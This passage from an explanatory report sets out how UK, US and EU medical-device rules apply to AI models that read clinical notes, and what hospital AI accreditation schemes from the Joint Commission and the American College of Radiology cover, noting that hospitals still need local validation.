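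In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also regulates software according to its medical purpose. NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes says that a product that uses generative AI to summarise consultations is likely to be a medical device. In Great Britain, a tool that a hospital makes and uses only internally generally doesn't need the marking required for sale. It still has to meet NHS clinical safety standards, so the MiADE team kept a hazard log and wrote a safety case. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

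The table shows how these rules would probably apply to common uses of note-reading models. A product's stated purpose and other details can change how the rules apply.

| Use | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Counting cases for research | Not a device | Not a device |
| Suggesting billing codes | Not a device | Not a device |
| Removing names before sharing notes | Not a device | Not a device |
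| Summarising a record for the treating doctor | Often exempt if the doctor can check the sources | Often a device |
| Warning of an imminent emergency | Device | Device |

A use that falls outside the device rules can still do harm. For example, a registry model that misses complications in one department can make unsafe care look safe. These uses need the same local tests, even though no device regulator will ask for the results. Privacy law still applies.

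### What accreditation adds

Accreditation in the United States now covers how hospitals manage AI. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance whose recommendations include local validation and monitoring. A summary in *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) advises hospitals to ask vendors for information about bias, test on local data, audit regularly for bias and train staff for their particular roles.

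The Joint Commission followed this in June 2026 with a voluntary certification that covers governance, data management, bias, safety monitoring and staff training. The certification does not validate individual tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) announced the first certification of a health network in July.

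The American College of Radiology plans a separate scheme to evaluate how radiology departments choose, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

Even if a certificate shows that a hospital has a committee, a monitoring plan and trained staff, it doesn't show that a particular model finds 90% of complications in that hospital's notes. A second hospital that wants to use the same model should ask the first for its test results, including the number of true cases and the scores for each department, and repeat the test on its own notes.
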